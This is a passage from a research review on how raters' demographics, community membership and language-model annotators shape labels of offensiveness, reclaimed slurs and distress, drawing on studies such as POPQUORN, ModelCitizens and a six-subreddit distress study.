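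Maurer and colleagues tested how stable such findings are by randomly splitting the D3CODE raters into two halves with similar backgrounds and analysing each half separately. Care was the only characteristic that had a clear effect on its own in both halves. Most of the effects they found involved a rater's characteristic combined with another characteristic or with a feature of the text, and only about half of all the effects appeared in both halves. A pool whose raters match a population's backgrounds can therefore still show patterns that don't appear in another such pool.

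### Race, age and gender

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset for studying demographic differences within one country. Its samples of raters matched the US population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. The comments include "Well, they are likely filthy rich..." and remarks about Israel, Palestinians and Muslims. In another task, 506 people rated the politeness of 3,718 emails, some from the energy company Enron and some that other participants had rewritten to sound more polite.

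Black raters scored the Reddit comments 0.29 points more offensive than White raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points more offensive than people aged 18 to 25. Education made no significant difference to offensiveness ratings, but people with a college degree found the emails 0.15 points less polite than people who had only finished high school.

Black raters also rated the emails as more polite than White raters did, and raters in their early sixties rated them as more polite than the youngest raters did. Greater sensitivity to rudeness would not explain these higher politeness scores. A habit of choosing higher numbers would raise both the offensiveness and politeness scores, although raters could also have real, separate reasons for each.

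Pei and Jurgens also compared their raters' offensiveness scores with those the same comments already had in an older dataset, Ruddit. White raters' averages correlated with the Ruddit scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian raters' averages at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens conclude that White people probably did most of the original labelling, but the comparison is weak evidence for this. A sample that mirrors the US population gives each comment about six White ratings and perhaps one Black rating, and a single rating is much noisier than an average of six. Agreement between raters was so low (an alpha of 0.29) that noise alone would reduce a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42.

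The group differences are less certain than they look, because Pei and Jurgens included a text effect but no rater effect. When Maurer and colleagues added a rater effect, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect by itself on the offensiveness ratings. This doesn't prove that the groups judge alike, because their method deliberately shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, and 262 raters are too few to settle the question. Two combinations of rater and comment characteristics still had an effect. The number of hateful words in a comment influenced older raters more than younger ones, and the number of people it named affected men's and women's ratings differently.

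For gender, the results are mostly small and do not all point the same way:

- In Sap and colleagues' first study, women rated anti-Black posts about a third of a standard deviation more offensive and more racist than men did.
- In POPQUORN, women rated Reddit comments 0.02 points less offensive than men, which is indistinguishable from zero. They rated emails 0.04 points less polite, a difference that is statistically significant but tiny.
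- Lee and colleagues found a significant difference between the labels of men and women in CREHate.
- In D3CODE, Maurer and colleagues found signs that women rate comments higher when these contain slurs related to prostitution.

Women are not consistently stricter or more lenient raters than men. Where a difference appears, it seems to depend on whom the text attacks. A mostly male pool might therefore label a cooking forum well enough but do badly on a forum where women discuss harassment.

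The same may be true of race. In Sap and colleagues' first study, Black raters found anti-Black posts somewhat more offensive than White raters did, but the two groups did not differ over posts in African American English. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) compares White raters with raters of colour in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. It treats the differences between them as differences in which wording goes with a higher hate score, not as fixed traits of either group.

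### How little demographics predict about one rater

The main objection to this work is that knowing a rater's demographic group barely helps predict how that person will label a text. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this objection on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

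Researchers trained a model to predict each rater's labels. It had one part that all raters shared and a separate final layer for each rater. They then added a layer shared by raters of the same gender, and did the same in turn for age, education and sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned raters to groups at random. For women, the model's F1 score was 62.2 without the gender layer, 62.3 with it and 62.4 with random groups. No demographic attribute improved the predictions significantly.

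This is good evidence against using people's demographics to predict their labels when some of their labels are already available. It is much weaker evidence that groups don't differ, because the basic model had already learned from about 17 labels by each person, and these reflect the person's strictness whatever its cause. If women were stricter on average, the model would have learned most of that from each woman's own labels. Orlikowski and colleagues say that group membership can still help as a starting estimate. They also note that the comments covered toxicity in general, and that group information might help more with texts about the groups in question.

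Other evidence suggests that individual differences are much larger than group differences. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed sexism labels for 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, with six raters per tweet and a model that included both text and rater effects. Gender, age, ethnicity, education and region together accounted for about 8 percent of the variation, and the tweets' content accounted for far more. However, Mohammadi and colleagues first removed 69 of the 725 raters because their groups were too small to analyse, so the 8 percent figure leaves out some of the people whom a homogeneous pool also misses.

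In the D3CODE experiment, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 percent of the variation in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9 percent, and differences between regions for 0.7 percent. Raters from the same region did not agree closely. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Davani and colleagues measured agreement of 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and 0.09 to 0.11 between one region and the rest.

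A small share of the variation can nevertheless go with a consistent shift in a group's average. If two groups of equal size have averages that are d standard deviations apart, group membership accounts for

d² / (d² + 4)

of the variation between individuals. With d at 0.3, that is about 2 percent. Now take a borderline comment that 56 percent of one group and 44 percent of the other would call hostile, which is the split that a gap of 0.3 produces if opinions follow a bell curve. A researcher who knew only someone's group could barely do better than a coin toss at guessing that person's label. But a majority vote among 101 people would produce the label "hostile" about 89 percent of the time in the first group and 11 percent of the time in the second. Personal differences largely cancel in a large group, while anything the members have in common remains.

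In D3CODE, region and country together account for under 4 percent of the variation, but the average score in the Arab countries is almost one and a half times the average in the Sinosphere.

The main source of error therefore depends on how the labels are used. When five people label a single comment, the choice of individuals affects the result more than where they come from, as the random groups in CREHate showed. When a researcher averages the labels on 2,000 comments from a subreddit and many people have shared the work, a bias common to the whole pool matters more. If the same three people label everything, both their individual differences and the pool's shared bias affect the average.

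The group gaps may also be smaller on ordinary comments than in these datasets. Pei and Jurgens deliberately chose many comments of middling offensiveness, and Davani and colleagues drew half of theirs from comments that had probably divided earlier raters. Most comments in most subreddits are harmless, and people of nearly any background would agree that they are. The risk is greatest in communities where borderline remarks are common.

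### Who the crowd workers are

Researchers can use these findings only if they know who did the labelling. Crowd work attracts some groups more than others. It can be done from home, which suits parents of young children and people whose health keeps them from other jobs. Díaz and colleagues cite this as a likely reason why most US crowd workers are women. They report that crowd workers in the Global South are disproportionately educated young men from the upper levels of local society. Low pay also narrows the pool. Studies they cite found median earnings of around $2 an hour, with only 4 percent of workers earning more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage.

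Even researchers who try to recruit a varied pool of raters struggle to get one. Sap and colleagues screened MTurk workers for racial and political diversity, but their larger group was still 85 percent White and 13 percent Black, with about twice as many liberals as conservatives. Davani and colleagues wanted at least 15 percent of the raters in each region to be 50 or older, because older people participate less in crowd work. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 53 of the 530 raters were that old.

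Most datasets give no such figures. Pei and Jurgens cite Bertie Vidgen and Leon Derczynski's review of 63 offensive-language datasets, only 12 of which described their annotators in detail. Lee and colleagues could find the raters' country for only one of seven widely used hate speech datasets, and its raters came from the United States and Canada. Many of the missing details would be easy to collect, since over 95 percent of POPQUORN's offensiveness raters filled in the demographic questionnaire. Other researchers have since reused those records to audit language models, as in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024).

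Matching a rater pool to the census does not make it representative in every way that affects ratings. The POPQUORN samples matched the US population in sex, age and race, but not in political or moral attitudes, which had some of the strongest effects on ratings in Sap and colleagues' experiments.

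## Comparisons of community members with outsiders and automated tools

The raters in those experiments mostly judged remarks about other people. Three studies instead recruited members of the group each text was about (in-group raters) and compared their labels with those of outsiders (out-group raters) or automated tools. Few datasets allow such comparisons. For example, *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found only six that mention their annotators' sexual orientation, which is needed to test whether gay and straight raters read anti-gay posts differently.

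### Harm that outsiders miss and harm that they add

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) took 2,520 short statements about eight groups for *ModelCitizens* from Toxigen, a dataset of machine-written remarks about minorities in which much of the hostility is only implied. One statement reads "All asians love kung fu movies". They hired 828 Americans through Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, to rate from 1 to 5 how toxic, offensive or harmful each statement was to the group it mentioned. Three members of that group and three outsiders rated each statement, and a score above 3 counted as toxic.

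Missed harm occurs when only in-group raters find a post toxic. In the study of fifty subreddits, it would hide abuse that members suffer. Amplified harm occurs when only out-group raters find a post toxic, and in the same study it would make members' ordinary conversation look abusive.

In-group and out-group labels differed on 27.5 percent of posts. Amplified harm was more common overall, but this depended on the group under discussion. The alphas in the table measure how much raters agreed with each other on posts about each group.

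| Group that the post is about | More common disagreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | Amplified harm | 0.32 |
| LGBTQ+ people | Amplified harm | 0.30 |
| Women | Amplified harm | 0.47 |
| Jewish people | Amplified harm | 0.41 |
| Asian people | Missed harm | 0.32 |
| Latino people | Roughly balanced | 0.34 |
| Mexican people | Roughly balanced | 0.40 |
| Muslims | Roughly balanced | 0.34 |

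Total disagreement was highest for posts about Black and LGBTQ+ people. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become especially alert to harm against some of these groups, and that outsiders therefore overestimate it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

Some of the 27.5 percent disagreement would appear even if membership made no difference. Suppose 30 percent of readers, members and outsiders alike, would call a post toxic. A majority of three readers would call it toxic about 22 percent of the time, so two groups of three would give it different labels about 34 percent of the time. Suvarna and colleagues did not compare their figure with the disagreement between randomly formed groups, although Lee and colleagues made that comparison for nationality.

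The direction of the disagreements is better evidence than their number that members and outsiders had different views. If their views were the same, outsiders would have missed harm about as often as they amplified it, but the two were not equally common. The two groups' ratings also differed significantly, but the statistical test did not account for differences between individual raters, so a few unusually strict outsiders could explain part of the gap.

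To test whether seeing the surrounding conversation would help outsiders, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write two Reddit-style threads around each statement, one hostile and one friendly, and kept the 4,302 that in-group raters found realistic. The added context reduced disagreement on posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups. On average, outsiders missed more harm than before, though they still amplified harm more often than they missed it. Context also made some seemingly benign posts about Muslims, Black people and women look toxic, while for the other groups it mostly moved labels from toxic to benign.

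Context therefore doesn't reliably bring outsiders' judgments closer to those of members. However, the threads were artificial, and a few model-written lines leave out most of what a regular forum reader knows, such as who is friends with whom.

### Models trained on members' labels

Suvarna and colleagues then tested ten existing models on 669 posts, treating the in-group labels as correct. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most accurate, at 69.7 percent. Perspective API, the Google-owned toxicity scorer that TeBlunthuis and colleagues had tested on news comments, scored 58.6 percent. About 40 percent of the posts in the dataset are toxic, so a program that always answered "not toxic" would have scored around 60 percent. Perspective mostly erred by missing toxic posts, which is unsurprising for statements that insult people politely, although such tools are usually criticized for flagging too much.

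The researchers also trained two open models on the in-group labels of the remaining posts. Training raised accuracy from 64.3 to 75.2 percent for the smaller model, LlamaCitizen-8B, and from 65.8 to 74.7 percent for GemmaCitizen-12B. LlamaCitizen was most accurate on posts about women (85.0 percent) and least accurate on posts about Latino and Jewish people (about 68 percent each). On posts with added context, it scored 74.5 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for the best of the existing models. It also outperformed the original Llama model by 2 to 4 points of F1 on three other datasets.

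To find out whether it mattered who had supplied the labels, the researchers trained the same Llama model in three ways:

| Labels used for training | Accuracy against in-group labels |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Out-group raters' | 72.3% |
| Majority vote of both | 74.9% |
| In-group raters' | 75.2% |

Suvarna and colleagues conclude that in-group labels may carry signals that out-group labels lack, but the evidence is thin. Out-group labels alone produced 8 of the 10.9 points of improvement, so most of the benefit came from training on anyone's judgments of such posts. The difference between in-group labels and the majority vote is two posts out of 669. The 2.9-point difference between in-group and out-group labels is about 19 posts, and chance could account for some of them. The test also favoured the model trained on in-group labels, because it used in-group labels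 as the correct answers.

### Who may use a reclaimed slur

Membership ought to matter most for reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves to show pride or friendship. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied posts containing the n-word, the f-word (here a slur for gay men) and the b-word (a slur for women). They collected about 12,000 posts and, for each slur, selected 100 that an automated classifier had rated either highly toxic or not toxic.

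The researchers recruited 21 annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for people who work in artificial intelligence, and interviewed seven of them. All the annotators belonged to communities that have reclaimed at least one of the slurs, so the study did not compare members with outsiders as raters. Each annotator judged each post twice, saying whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech if its author were a member of the group, and again if the author were an outsider.

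| Slur | Would report if author is a member | Alpha | Would report if author is an outsider | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 29% | 0.17 | 56% | 0.24 |
| b-word | 41% | 0.20 | 56% | 0.25 |
| n-word | 24% | 0.17 | 54% | −0.06 |

Annotators were about half as likely to want a post containing the f-word or the n-word reported if they imagined that a member had written it. Many of these judgments depend on whether the writer is a member, and researchers leave that information out when they give annotators only the text of a comment.

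The annotators also disagreed about which posts to report. The highest alpha for any question was 0.33, for whether a use of the b-word was derogatory. Agreement on whether to report outsiders' use of the n-word was slightly worse than chance. Annotators can disagree this much even if each follows a consistent rule. If three annotators would report every outsider who used the word and three would report none of them, alpha would be about −0.2.

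The interviews and comments point to several sources of disagreement. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they thought it belonged mainly to gay men who are not trans. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Both people interviewed about the n-word thought only community members should use it, but one had grown up in Nigeria, where other slurs were more common.

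Some of the disagreement may have had less to do with values. Chance and colleagues did not train their annotators, and some found it hard to tell kinds of reclamation apart. About 12 percent of the labels for the b-word are missing, partly because some posts used the word to mean a dog.

The sample is also tiny and unusual, since people in AI research networks know more than most about automated moderation. Chance and colleagues do not claim that their findings generalise, and they say they had too little data on each slur for statistically significant results. The paper gives six annotators for the f-word and nine for the b-word in one passage, but reverses these numbers in another. The totals in its appendix fit the first version. The study is good evidence that members can disagree widely, but it can't show how common each view is among Black people, LGBTQ+ people or women.

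### Perspective API and the imagined author

Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators' answers with Perspective's score for "identity attack", which runs from 0 to 1. They used this measure:

distance = average over posts of | share of annotators who would report the post − Perspective's score |

If two of six annotators would report a post and Perspective scores it 0.80, the distance for that post is |0.33 − 0.80|, or 0.47. Perspective receives no information about the author, so the researchers compared the same scores with both sets of answers.

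| Slur | Distance if author is a member | Distance if author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Overall, Perspective's scores were closer to the judgments about outsiders. Nearly all of this difference comes from the n-word. There was practically no difference for the f-word. For the b-word, which has become common in everyday speech and in brand names, the scores were slightly closer to the judgments about members.

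Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word are probably closer to annotators' judgments about outsiders because it reacts to the word itself. It scored none of the 100 posts below 0.40, whereas annotators would on average report 24 percent of them if members had written them and 54 percent if outsiders had. A program that gave every post containing the word a score of about 0.5, whatever else the post said, would also come closer to the judgments about outsiders. In either case, a Black user's friendly message gets a score suited to a stranger's insult.

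Perspective scored some posts containing the f-slur too high and others too low. Its score for a post about smoking twenty cigarettes at once, which used the word in its British sense, was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report a community member for it. Its score for a post that told someone to shut up and called them a version of the slur was 0.90 lower than the share who would report an outsider for it.

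The distance measure treats a score of 0.7 as if it meant that 70 percent of people would report the post. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the scores instead reflect the model's confidence on an artificial dataset in which half the comments are toxic, and do not correspond to severity or to agreement between annotators. If all the n-word scores were 0.2 too high, for example, correcting them would bring them closer to the judgments about members and could take them further from those about outsiders. The distances are therefore a rough guide to how Perspective treats each slur.

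Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, announced in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will stop working after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. The company offers users no direct help in moving to another system.

The closure affects a large body of research. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 50 that use it to measure online discussion. They criticise Jigsaw for never documenting who annotated the data behind the scores. Researchers could see that Perspective flagged reclaimed slurs and African American English too often, but could not tell whether the cause was the rater pool, the instructions or the choice of texts. Some biases also affect comparisons between countries. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an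 abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49 percent. Two studies of the same forum in different years could therefore report a change in its members' behaviour when only the model had changed. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to rerun the old analyses. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can at least still study those scores.

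None of the replacements examined fully solves these problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw published, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service can change while its name stays the same. Models such as Llama Guard let researchers write their own definition in the prompt, which makes the standard visible, but the standard still depends on who writes the prompt.

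### Reading distress in six subreddits

*ModelCitizens* used machine-written statements, and the slur study used isolated posts. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) comes closest to the problem of describing online communities, because it used real posts from six subreddits and collected separate labels from people who matched each one. The subreddits were r/AskMen, r/TwoXChromosomes (a forum for women), r/NonBinary, r/Veterans, r/Mommit (for mothers) and r/daddit (for fathers). For each post, raters judged whether the writer's distress was absent, mild, or at least moderate. If they saw any distress, they also said whether the writer was seeking support.

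In the final dataset, 321 Americans hired through Prolific made 9,587 judgments of 1,198 posts. Each post had about four in-group and four out-group raters. In-group raters shared the identity the forum was centered on, so a mother counted as in-group for r/Mommit even if she had never visited it. Only 35 percent of in-group raters used their subreddit at least occasionally. Those who were not already part of the community spent five to ten minutes browsing it before rating.

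In the study by Aquilina and colleagues, only the in-group raters knew which subreddit the posts came from. Any difference between the two groups of raters could be due to their identity, to knowing the source, or to both. To separate these effects, researchers would have to tell half the raters in each group where the posts came from. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe their results as effects of the reading condition.

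The two sets of raters found distress in 77.2 and 77.1 percent of judgments. The researchers then combined the in-group ratings for each post into one community label, using a statistical method that gives less weight to inconsistent raters. When testing an in-group rater, they left that person's own rating out of the label. In-group raters matched the label 82.3 percent of the time and out-group raters 80.5 percent. After adjusting for differences between posts and between individual raters, the odds of a match were 18 percent higher for in-group raters (95 percent confidence interval, 1 to 39 percent). This advantage is probably real but small, and in-group raters had no advantage for support-seeking.

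Small differences in the totals can conceal large ones on particular posts, as these examples show:

- A veteran described struggling with the noise of fireworks, which had got worse over the years. Veterans called the distress mild, and outsiders called it moderate or worse.
- A pregnant woman joked that her baby would burst out of her as in the film *Alien*. Mothers judged her distress moderate or worse, and outsiders saw none.
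- A father wrote that his daughter had woken her twin brother with a toy hammer so that his screams would bring their parents. Fathers saw moderate distress or worse, and outsiders saw none.

Some raters explained how they read such posts. One veteran wrote that veterans "have a habit of hiding our true feelings/emotions" and that readers must look between the lines. These examples come from posts on which the two groups disagreed, so they illustrate how readings can differ but not how often they do.

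Most of the posts were also easier to interpret than usual. For each subreddit, Aquilina and colleagues selected 160 posts using keyword searches and a language model that looked for distress and requests for support. They drew the other 40 at random, and the two groups differed more on these. The odds that fathers would see distress in a post from r/daddit were about seven times those for outsiders, although with so few posts the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22. In r/Veterans, outsiders judged that the writer was seeking support 86 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for veterans. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

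Raters may disagree less about hostility when they judge ordinary comments, but they seem to disagree more about distress in ordinary posts, because such posts may only hint at how the writer feels. A researcher who tests outsiders on posts that show obvious distress could wrongly conclude that outsiders can rate the whole forum well enough.

It is less clear which communities most need in-group raters. On the random posts, the advantage in matching the community label was clearest in r/NonBinary, but in the full sample the strongest hints of an advantage were in the two parenting forums. Experience of the subreddit made little difference. In-group raters who were new to it matched the label 82.1 percent of the time, and those who already used it 82.6 percent, a gap that could easily be chance. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that deeply involved members would have a larger advantage, but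 they had few such members to test this with.

### Language models on the same posts

Aquilina and colleagues gave several language models the same posts and the raters' codebook, but not the name of the subreddit. They compared each model's answers with the in-group labels and counted how often it rated the distress too high or too low.

| Labeller | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|
| Out-group raters, combined | 18% | 19% |
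| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.6% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 (open) | 23% | 15% |
| Ministral-3 (open) | 33% | 7% |
| Olmo-3 (open) | 42% | 4% |

The three open models all rated distress too high more often than too low. The three leading proprietary models differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to rate distress too high and Claude Opus 4 too low, while GPT-5's errors were about as balanced as those of the human outsiders. But GPT-5 tended to overrate distress when members saw little or none, and it often underrated the more serious cases. These three proprietary models date from 2025, and their successors may err differently.

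A model's bias can matter more than its accuracy. GPT-5 and Gemini matched the community labels slightly better than the typical in-group rater did, with average F1 scores of 0.615 and 0.609 against 0.567, and Claude did about as well as that rater. These scores are not enough to show that any of the three could replace a member, because a single model's bias does not average out over a forum. The same forum would look considerably more distressed if Gemini labelled it than if Claude did.

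The errors also differed between communities. Under the basic prompt, the open models overrated distress in 40 to 42 percent of posts from r/NonBinary, r/TwoXChromosomes and r/Veterans, but in 27 percent of posts from r/AskMen. Such differential error can create false differences between groups. A study that used these models to compare r/TwoXChromosomes with r/AskMen would exaggerate how distressed the women were relative to the men, by the standard of each forum's in-group raters.

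The open models overrated distress less in every subreddit when they were told which subreddit a post came from, asked to judge as its members would, and shown examples. Total error fell in five of the six subreddits, but by no more than 3.5 percentage points. The models also missed more distress. The share of posts they rated too low rose from 8 to 17 percent in r/TwoXChromosomes, and in r/AskMen the increase in underrating outweighed the reduction in overrating. This trade-off might be acceptable to a researcher estimating the average level of distress, but it would be more worrying for a support service that relied on the labels to find people in trouble.

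### How far a few members can speak for a community

Suvarna and colleagues recommend in-group labels as the gold standard for detecting toxicity. A year later, the slur study, led by that paper's second author, Christina Chance, concluded that in-group annotation alone cannot produce reliable labels for reclaimed language. The two positions can be reconciled, because members' judgments can differ from outsiders' on average even when members often disagree with each other. Recruiting members is therefore worthwhile, but recruiting only a few is risky.

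In five of the six subreddits in the distress study, all but r/NonBinary, in-group raters agreed with one another about severity slightly less than out-group raters did. This may be because members drew on their own different experiences, while outsiders had little to rely on beyond the text and the codebook.

People can also understand a remark in the same way and still label it differently. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset whose raters labelled posts as hateful, offensive or normal. It found that 42.6 percent of all disagreement was between "hateful" and "offensive". These raters agree that the post is objectionable but differ over how bad it has to be to count as hate.

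The agreement figures give a rough idea of how many members a researcher would need. If alpha is treated as the reliability of a single rating, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings:

reliability = k × alpha / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha)

In-group agreement about severity ranged from an alpha of 0.53 in r/Veterans to 0.29 in r/TwoXChromosomes. To reach a reliability of 0.8, a researcher would need about four veterans per post in the first community and about ten women per post in the second. Alpha was 0.17 for whether to report a member who uses the n-word, so that question would need about twenty raters. These studies used between three and nine in-group raters per post. At ten raters per comment, labelling all 100,000 comments in the hostility study would take a million ratings, so in practice members could label only a sample.

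Collecting more ratings makes the average more stable but doesn't make the raters representative. In *ModelCitizens*, 90 percent of the Jewish in-group raters were men, and 93 percent of the in-group raters for women were Christian. Averaging would also hide the views of people like the trans interviewee who thought the f-word was someone else's to reclaim, so a researcher who wanted to keep those views would need a method that preserves disagreement.

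## Audits of whose judgements language models reproduce

A language model's labels can match one demographic group's judgements better than another's. To audit a model for this, researchers take a dataset that records each rater's background, have the model label the same texts, and compare its labels with those of each group. Most audits begin with a prompt that describes no particular kind of rater, because researchers normally use LLM annotators that way. Some then add demographic prompting, which means telling the model to label as a person of a stated gender, race, age or education would.

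Sebastin Santy and colleagues established the approach for these audits in 2023 with NLPositionality. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, describe its toxicity data, in which 1,082 volunteers labelled 299 social media posts. GPT-4's labels were closest to those of Asian Americans. Later audits produced different results. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, cite two studies of the POPQUORN dataset. Both found that LLM labels best matched those of White raters, but only one found a closer match with women than with men. A 2024 draft of the same paper also lists, in a table, an audit of GPT-4's safety labels that found no clear pattern.

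### How often and how closely the labels match

Brown and colleagues argue that the problem is small. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label the NLPositionality posts, the Reddit comments and emails in POPQUORN, and a sample of comments on Wikipedia edits. Each model used three prompts per dataset, so every text received nine labels, 75,223 in all. They recorded whether each human rating exactly matched the model's label, then estimated how the chance of a match depended on the rater's gender, race and education.

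The gaps were small, and their direction depended on the dataset. The models tended to match White raters more often on offensiveness and politeness, but matched other raters more often in NLPositionality. They matched men less often than other raters in NLPositionality and more often on Wikipedia. Even the largest gap made a match only about 5 percent more likely for one group than for another. Disagreement among the human raters about a text was by far the best predictor of a match, partly because a single label can't match every rater when they chose different labels.

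Brown and colleagues conclude that social scientists can use LLM labels "without substantial representational harms". A small average gap is weak support for this, because a five-point difference in error between two forums can be larger than the real difference between them. They also write in their limitations section that such mixed results can't give clear evidence about bias in language models.

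Exact matching is a crude test on a five-point scale because a miss by one point counts the same as a miss by four. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Johannes Schäfer and colleagues measured how far the labels from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were from each of three ratings of every POPQUORN text. Their statistical model included text and rater effects.

On offensiveness, the labels from GPT-4o and Claude were 0.22 and 0.19 points further from Black raters' than from White raters'. On politeness, the gaps were 0.14 and 0.15. The distance on offensiveness also grew by about 0.01 points with each year of a rater's age, or roughly 0.4 points over forty years. Gender and occupation made no significant difference. Raters who had not finished high school were 0.34 to 0.57 points further from the models on politeness than raters with more education, but only 76 of the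 11,151 politeness ratings came from them. All the demographic traits together explained less than 2 percent of the variation in distance.

Alipour and colleagues tried to find out what explains the rest. They used about 219,000 ratings from five datasets on offensive language and hate speech, and labels from GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a smaller open model called Solar. Like Brown and colleagues, they predicted whether a model's label would match a rater's exactly. With only the dataset and the rater's gender and ethnicity, a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1 came to 0.015. It rose to 0.213 when they added the following:

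- the text's difficulty, measured by how much its raters disagreed
- the rater's sensitivity, measured by how high their label ranked among all the labels for that text
- how closely the rater agreed with others of the same gender and ethnicity
- the label that the rater had given

Difficulty had one of the largest effects, but the racial gap remained after controlling for these factors. The odds of a match were 11 percent lower for Black raters than for White raters, and 12 percent lower for Asian raters. If a model matches White raters 60 percent of the time, it matches Black raters about 57 percent of the time. This three-point gap is well within the range that Brown and colleagues found, so the two papers disagree less about the size of the gap than about whether it matters.

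Sensitivity and demographics are also not fully separate explanations. If Black raters find more comments offensive on average, they will rank as more sensitive, so controlling for sensitivity removes part of the difference between them and other raters. The regression also had no separate effect for each rater, so its results are less certain than one would expect from 219,000 observations.

### Why small groups look harder to match

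Alipour and colleagues also averaged each group's ratings of a post and correlated these averages with the model's labels. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

| Dataset | Correlation with Black raters | Correlation with White raters |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN (offensiveness) | 0.42 | 0.67 |
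| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.45 | 0.59 |

This was the only demographic difference that was in the same direction in all five datasets. The models' labels were closer to women's than to men's in four datasets but not in the Social Bias Inference Corpus. In that dataset, GPT-4o mini and Gemini also matched Hispanic raters slightly better than White ones, but they matched White raters better in two others.

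The table probably overstates the racial gap, because Black raters' averages rest on fewer ratings and are noisier. Pei and Jurgens' comparison with Ruddit has the same problem. In POPQUORN, noise alone would lower a correlation of 0.67 with White raters' averages to about 0.43 with Black raters' averages, close to the observed 0.42. The regression avoids this problem by comparing the model with one rater at a time.

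Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, met the same difficulty and measured its effect. They tested 23 open models on 43,402 judgments by 971 people, who had rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails. The ratings came from a collection compiled for *Beyond Demographics* (2025). They recorded the probability each model gave to each of the five possible answers, rather than a single answer, and compared these probabilities with the group's label distribution.

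In one of the Reddit comments, the writer hopes for the end of laws that control what women can do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated the comment from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). The last row gives the probabilities from Llama 70B with no persona.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
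| Llama 70B | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The men and the women both average 2.5, so a comparison of averages would treat them as identical. Occhipinti and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, which treats each distribution as a heap of earth spread over the scale. It is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where moving the whole heap by one point counts as 1. To calculate it, take the share of each distribution at or below each of the first four points and add up the differences:

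distance from the men = |0 − 0| + |0.07 − 0.50| + |0.47 − 1| + |0.99 − 1| = 0.97

The largest possible distance on this scale is 4, so the similarity score is

similarity = 1 − distance / 4 = 1 − 0.97 / 4 = 0.76

The same calculation gives 0.64 for the women. Llama's answer is therefore closer to the men's ratings on this comment, although eight people are far too few to generalize about men and women.

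Across all three tasks, most models were closest to White raters, and every model was closer to college-educated raters than to those with a high-school education. Their closeness to men and to women differed by less than 0.01. The average gap between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models, which are trained only to continue text, and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. A gap of 0.047 is like moving 19 percent of the probability by one point on the scale. The pattern was weaker on offensiveness, where the racial gap for tuned models fell to 0.023 and most of them were closest to raters with no more than a high-school education.

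The similarity score also favours groups with more raters per comment. Suppose half of a group would rate a comment 2 and half would rate it 3, and a model gives each answer a probability of exactly one half. With very many raters, the model's similarity would be 1. With four raters per comment, chance imbalances would lower the average to about 0.95. With one rater, the group's recorded distribution would be a single point, and the score would be 0.875. The model would appear to favour the four-rater group over the one-rater group by almost 0.08, although it predicted both groups perfectly.

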